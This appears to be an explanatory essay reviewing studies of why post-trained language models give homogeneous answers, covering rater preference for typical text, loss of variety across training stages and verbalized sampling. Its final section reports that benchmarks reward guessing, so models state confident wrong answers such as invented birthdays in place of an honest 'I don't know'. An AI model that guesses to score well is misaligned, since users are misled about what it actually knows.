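Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended requests people had sent to chatbots. For 100 of these, they drew 50 answers from each of more than 70 models, using nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. They turned each answer into a vector representing its meaning and measured how similar the vectors were. A similarity near 1 means two answers say almost the same thing, and one near 0 means they are unrelated.

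For the 25 models reported in detail, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Answers to different requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, whereas a chatbot that said "I don't know" to everything would have scored 1. The assistants' answers therefore varied widely from one request to another, but little when the same request was sampled repeatedly. These requests were fairly specific, so the result may not hold for small talk.

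Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that two answers to one request will be similar even when they contain different ideas. For example, "time is a river" and "time is a thief" share a subject, a form and a style. When they sorted answers by idea, pairs with different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8. Some convergence therefore remains after this correction, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

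Counting ideas avoids the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues asked each of 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for 50 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people would make it today.

Davey and colleagues compared models with people on 390 prompts in 13 languages. Most prompts had three or more human answers, and the team drew 50 answers to each prompt from 23 open models.

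| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Comparing one model's answers with each other is relevant to a user who always consults the same assistant, but there is no equivalent human data because nobody asked one person the same question 50 times. It is fairer to compare the similarity between different models with the similarity between different people, which reduces the gap from 0.200 to 0.093. Answer length might explain some of this smaller gap. Cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the gap for a single model, but the researchers didn't report that check for pairs of different models.

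### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the sameness to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, they will give higher scores to typical answers. The researchers describe the reward for an answer y to a message x as

reward = true quality + α × log p(y | x)

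Here p is the probability under the base model, which has only been pretrained, and α measures how much raters favour typical text. The estimates of α come from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, where both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, and α was estimated at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

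This is good evidence that ratings favour probable text, but weaker evidence of why they do. A clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful than an equally correct but muddled one, so some of α could reflect real quality.

RLHF raises the reward while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

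p(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

When α is positive, the exponent is greater than one, which sharpens the distribution just as lowering the temperature would. The second factor favours answers that raters think are better.

A variation on the toy corpus separates the two effects. Suppose that before preference training, "I don't know" has a probability of 10%, "I'm cooking" has 4%, and 43 other specific replies have 2% each. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. If raters dislike "I don't know", they score it one point below every specific reply.

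| | "I don't know" | "I'm cooking" | The other 43 replies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Raters only favour typical text | 99.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Raters only dislike "I don't know" | 0.0005% | 4.4% | 95.6% |
| Both | 0.7% | 59.4% | 39.9% |

If raters only preferred typical text, almost every reply would be the generic one. But raters also dislike empty answers, so the most typical specific reply takes its place. These values of α and β are only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the calculation uses whole replies.

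Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that the formula also amplifies any other difference in reward, even one that comes from a slight majority among raters. With β at 0.1, if one answer scores 0.3 higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 20.

### Much of the variety disappears before preference training

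Raters' preferences do not seem to be the whole explanation. Three studies measured variety after each training stage and found that it had often fallen sharply before the preference stage. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained.

| Model and test | After example answers | After preference pairs | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters, poems | 46% | 24% | – |
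| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Zephyr, 200 questions | 93% | 86% | – |

The Tulu figures come from Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, and over two-thirds of the loss of variety came before the preference stage. The Zephyr figures come from *The Alignment Tax* (2026), which counted groups of similar answers among ten samples. It calls DPO the main cause, but the number of groups fell by about 0.6 at each stage. The share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group did rise mostly at the DPO stage, from 1.5% to 4%.

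The difference between the two Olmo models suggests that the choice of example answers matters. Think lost 62% of its variety when it was trained on answers written by two other models. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources and lost 38%, although its training started from the already narrowed Think model. The models that wrote the examples were trained as assistants, so some of this early loss may come indirectly from their preference training.

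*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that likelihood training can raise or lower the variety of a model's output towards that of the target data. But if the training examples all lean one way, the model will too. Dierking and colleagues trained models on answers that always took the same side in everyday dilemmas about cultural values. Early in the first epoch, the models were already choosing that side on nearly all new questions. The same narrowing occurred with RLHF and DPO.

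The favourite answers may already be present in the base model, before it is trained as an assistant. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, gave base models the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and got varied completions. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, a base Llama model compared time to a river in 87% of its completions. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, also suggest that the usual format of chatbot prompts may reduce variety.

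Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama model on about 1,000 examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. The fine-tuned model did not adopt that comparison, and compared time to a river in 48% of its replies. An example that used the model's existing most common comparison made that comparison more frequent. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens preferences from pretraining but does not introduce new ones.

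That conclusion is too strong, because their model learned an implausible metaphor for time after seeing it five to seven times. Real post-training data can contain far more repetition. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's tendency to write about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. According to *Narrative Flattening* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno found that such recurring names and settings came from preference data, not pretraining text.

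### Where the comparison with old chatbots fails

In both cases, the dominant reply is usually already probable, as the river metaphor was in the base Llama model. The two problems otherwise differ in several ways.

Jiang and colleagues used random sampling throughout and still got similar answers, although it would restore variety in the toy corpus. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which models had to choose among options that should have been equally likely and over 94% of calls returned the same one.

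Assistants' answers to different requests have low similarity, which shows that they also make much better use of the message than early chatbots did. Frequency plays a less direct role too. In a preliminary check, Fortier and colleagues found that a metaphor's frequency in pretraining text does not by itself predict whether models will converge on it.

Finally, some of the lost variety was worthless. On one set of programming problems, more than 90% of the fall in Olmo's variety came from making fewer mistakes, rather than from less variety among correct solutions. The trade-off is harder in story writing, where sixteen stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 different ones, compared with about 2.6 after post-training. But an automatic judge preferred the post-trained model's stories more than 97% of the time.

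A different prompt can bring back some of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, is to ask the model for five answers with their probabilities. On the Tulu poems, this kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety after DPO, compared with 24% for an ordinary request. When people rated how different the two jokes in a pair were, on a scale from 1 to 4, the average rose from 1.83 for ordinary requests to 3.01 for verbalized sampling. But asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93, so most of that gain came from asking for several at once. The probabilities helped more with poems, which scored 1.90 for single requests, 2.07 for lists and 2.39 for lists with probabilities.

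### Two meanings of "I don't know"

"I don't know" was usually an empty reply when it came from an early chatbot, but it can also be an honest way to say that the model lacks the information. An assistant that avoids the phrase altogether loses this honest use as well as the empty one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. "I don't know" would have been the best answer, and not a generic one, because it would have depended on whether the model had the answer to this question.

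Likelihood training does not reliably teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. People who write down a birthday usually know it, so the training text contains little about which birthdays the model will fail to learn. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model with well-calibrated probabilities must make some factual errors. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always says "I don't know" avoids these errors, but it is a very poor model of human text.

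They argue that later training fails to correct the problem because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Even a birthday guessed at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

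Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores zero. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from guessing is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point. If p is 0.3, guessing loses 0.4 points on average, so the model should answer "I don't know".

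The argument shows what the tests reward, but it doesn't show how much they have changed models' behaviour. Kalai and colleagues did not count how often models say "I don't know" before and after training on such scores. They reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. The reward models' higher scores for confident answers would also weaken that match.

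Methods designed to reduce generic replies could make this problem worse. Maximum mutual information penalises "I don't know" even when it is honest, and distinct-n falls when a model gives that same honest reply to many questions it can't answer. Neither accounts for what the model knows. A better check is whether the model says "I don't know" mainly to questions it would otherwise get wrong.
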